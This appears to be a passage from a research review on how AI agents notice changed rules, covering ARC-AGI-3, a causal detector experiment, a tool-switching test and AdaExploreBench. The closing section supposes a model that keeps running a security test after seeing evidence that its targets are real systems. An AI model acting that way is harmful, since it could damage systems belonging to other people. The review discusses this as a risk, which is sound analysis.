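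Keeping the full record of past episodes avoids the problem, because the agent can go back to the original evidence. With Kimi K3, the full record led to better results than any of the four methods that condensed experience into lessons, prompts or workflows. But with Claude Opus 5, two of those methods reached higher peaks than the full record did. Li and colleagues looked at individual games to explain the differences. These examples illustrate how a summary can do harm, but not how often it does.

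The best models have become very good at unfamiliar games within a single year. ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, and ddxgz, in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, reported early scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, against a human baseline of 100%. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, now lists these results:

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | November 17, 2026 | 100.00% |
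| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 10, 2026 | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9, 2026 | 97.72% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October 17, 2026 | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 7, 2026 | 2.82% |

Smaller models are still far behind, so the ability seems to have appeared suddenly in the largest models. The surrounding software may matter too. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, models carry forward either notes they chose to keep or a shortened version of their earlier reasoning. Both are ways of storing a world model as text.

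It is less clear that models improve with practice at one long, complicated game. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test in which a model repeatedly plays an obscure, card-based board game and takes notes between attempts. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), published on July 1, reports little evidence of learning from experience. That result is older than the ARC-AGI-3 scores above, and Epoch AI's page for its researcher Benjamin Ou lists an update dated October 7. The result is therefore best read as a finding about models from the first half of the year.

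### Giving up a rule that used to work

A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 does not show that a model will detect when a rule it has confirmed stops being true. The tests of that ability used other models, some much weaker than the current best.

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) adapts an experiment from child psychology for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent places any of five objects on a detector, which lights up according to a hidden rule. At first, the detector needs A and B together. After it has lit up a certain number of times, the rule changes without notice, and in the main experiment the detector then needs C, D and E. The agent has 75 actions and can answer at any point by naming the objects and the type of rule.

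The researchers compared the plain model with two assisted versions. One had a prompt that led it through stages, from testing single objects to checking its conclusion. The other had the same prompt and a monitor, the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, which notified the agent when it judged that a rule had stopped working. The table sorts 50 episodes for each version by when the agent answered.

| Version | Before the change | After the change, detector never lit again | Detector lit again, correct answer | Detector lit again, wrong answer |
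|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 13 | 7 | 22 | 8 |
| With stages | 3 | 14 | 31 | 2 |
| With stages and monitor | 4 | 3 | 41 | 2 |

No agent that made the detector light up again gave the old answer, A and B. The plain model's eight wrong answers in this group each named all five objects. It had dropped the old rule but had not identified which objects the new one needed. Moving through the stages mostly fixed this failure to identify the objects, while the monitor mainly kept agents from answering too soon.

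Alderete and colleagues say the agents in the second column answered before seeing any evidence of the new rule. Their classification can't quite establish this, because it counts only the times the detector lit up. An agent that tried A and B again, saw them fail and still answered "A and B" would be in the same column. The monitor reduced this group from 14 to 3, and because it is supposed to react when a rule stops working, some of these agents may well have seen a failure. The result that no agent kept to the old rule also follows partly from how the agents were classified. An agent could light the detector again only with C, D and E on it, so every agent in the last two columns had already found a combination that worked.

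### When the reliable tool changes

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts a card-sorting test in which the sorting rule changes without warning. A scheduling assistant has three groups of tools, A, B and C, that do the same job under different names. Only one group works at a time, and calls to the others return a bare failure message. Group A works for the first 15 turns and B for the next 25. At turn 40 the run splits into three copies: one in which B keeps working, one in which A works again, and one in which C works for the first time. The copies split in the same way at turn 65.

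The table gives the percentage of tasks completed after turn 40, with 16 runs per model.

| Model | B keeps working | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 100 | 87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94 | 75 | 66 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100 | 99 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80 | 74 | 39 |

All four models did worst when the answer was a group, C, that had never worked before. The agent then has to give up two beliefs, that the group that used to work, B, still does and that C does not. B's failures contradict the first belief, but the agent learns nothing new about C until it tries C.

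The models failed in different ways. DeepSeek V4 Pro tended to settle on one group early and stay with it, so a run went either very well or very badly. GPT-5.5 called several groups on most turns. After C became the working group, only a quarter of its calls went to C, but this was enough to complete 87% of tasks. Ye's main score multiplies the shares of calls that go to the working group after each change, so two shares of 0.5 give 0.25. GPT-5.5 does badly on this score even though it rarely abandons the working tool. Calling several groups uses extra calls, but it also protects the agent against a change it hasn't noticed.

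A simple instruction helped the stronger models. Ye told each model to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, but MiMo-V2.5 gained only 0.02 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 0.07. GPT-5.5 could evidently already follow the change, but it seems to have hedged without the instruction.

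### Changes that are harder to see

In many environments, a changed rule only makes decisions somewhat worse, without the error message a broken tool would give, so the agent must look for the reason. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 256 problems of this kind. Each is set in an area such as healthcare or cybersecurity, and the agent chooses among four responses of increasing strength. A hidden rule determines which response is best, based on a few of the available measurements. The agent can invent test cases to see how well each response would do, and it decides how many cases to try.

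The rules change partway through. One relevant measurement stops mattering, another takes its place, and a third reverses its effect. In a cybersecurity problem, for instance, many failed logins might call for a stronger response before the change and a weaker one after it. The agent gets no warning, but its results get worse. In the table, an accuracy of 0 matches random choice and 100 is perfect. The last column scores, out of 100, how well the agent could describe what had changed.

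| Model | Accuracy | Test cases tried | Identifying the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 88 | 63.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 99 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9 | 113 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 42 | 25.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 23 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6 | 13 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 8 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 5 | 6.3 |

The six best models lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch of decisions after the change. By the last two batches they had partly recovered but were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. When the researchers left the rule unchanged, average accuracy over whole episodes rose by 6.2 points.

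Forcing the agents to explore more raised the average number of cases they tried from 34 to 54, but accuracy fell by 2 points. Repeating an old test case was more useful, since a different answer is direct evidence of a change. Within most of the stronger models, agents identified the change better in episodes with more repeats, although this is only a correlation.

Old evidence could also hurt performance. By default, the software removed past decisions from the agent's context and left only the cases the agent had chosen to test. Keeping the past decisions visible helped most models, but Qwen3.8-27B got worse. It tested much less, and Wang and colleagues think it relied on evidence from before the change. DreamerV3 had a similar problem with outdated data in its full replay buffer.

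In 36.3% of the episodes that allowed a comparison, the agent described the same rule before and after the change. For GPT-6 Luna, the figure was 65.6%. These agents may have kept an old rule they had learned, or they may never have learned it properly. On average, agents identified only 61% of the measurements that mattered. An agent that had never noticed that failed logins mattered, for example, would give the same description after their effect reversed.

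Agents were worse at noticing reversals than replacements. They caught the full replacement but missed the reversal in 17.7% of episodes, and caught the reversal but missed the replacement in 4.1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that existing beliefs about how a measurement works are hard to revise. The scoring may account for some of the difference, because an agent gets credit for a reversal only if it had the direction right before and after the change.

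*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) tests whether an agent detects a rule change separately from what it does next, so an agent could get full marks for detection and still follow its old plan. In its AutumnBench games, the agent first explores an environment freely, then enters a version in which one rule changes at some point, and has to say when. It scores 1 for the correct time step, part of a point for a later one and 0 for an earlier one. The agent presumably expects a change because the task asks when it happens, which makes this easier than the tests that give no warning.

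### A false belief supplied by instructions

An agent's instructions can also give it a false belief about its environment. Suppose an operator tells a language model that it is testing the security of a simulated network, but a configuration error has connected it to real systems. The model's belief would come from its instructions and not from training on an environment whose rules later changed, so this would not be an out-of-date world model in the sense used elsewhere. The failure could look much the same, though, if the model saw evidence that the systems were real and carried on with its plan. It could also do far more harm than a scheduling assistant that wastes some tool calls by ignoring evidence of a change, because it could damage systems that belong to other people.
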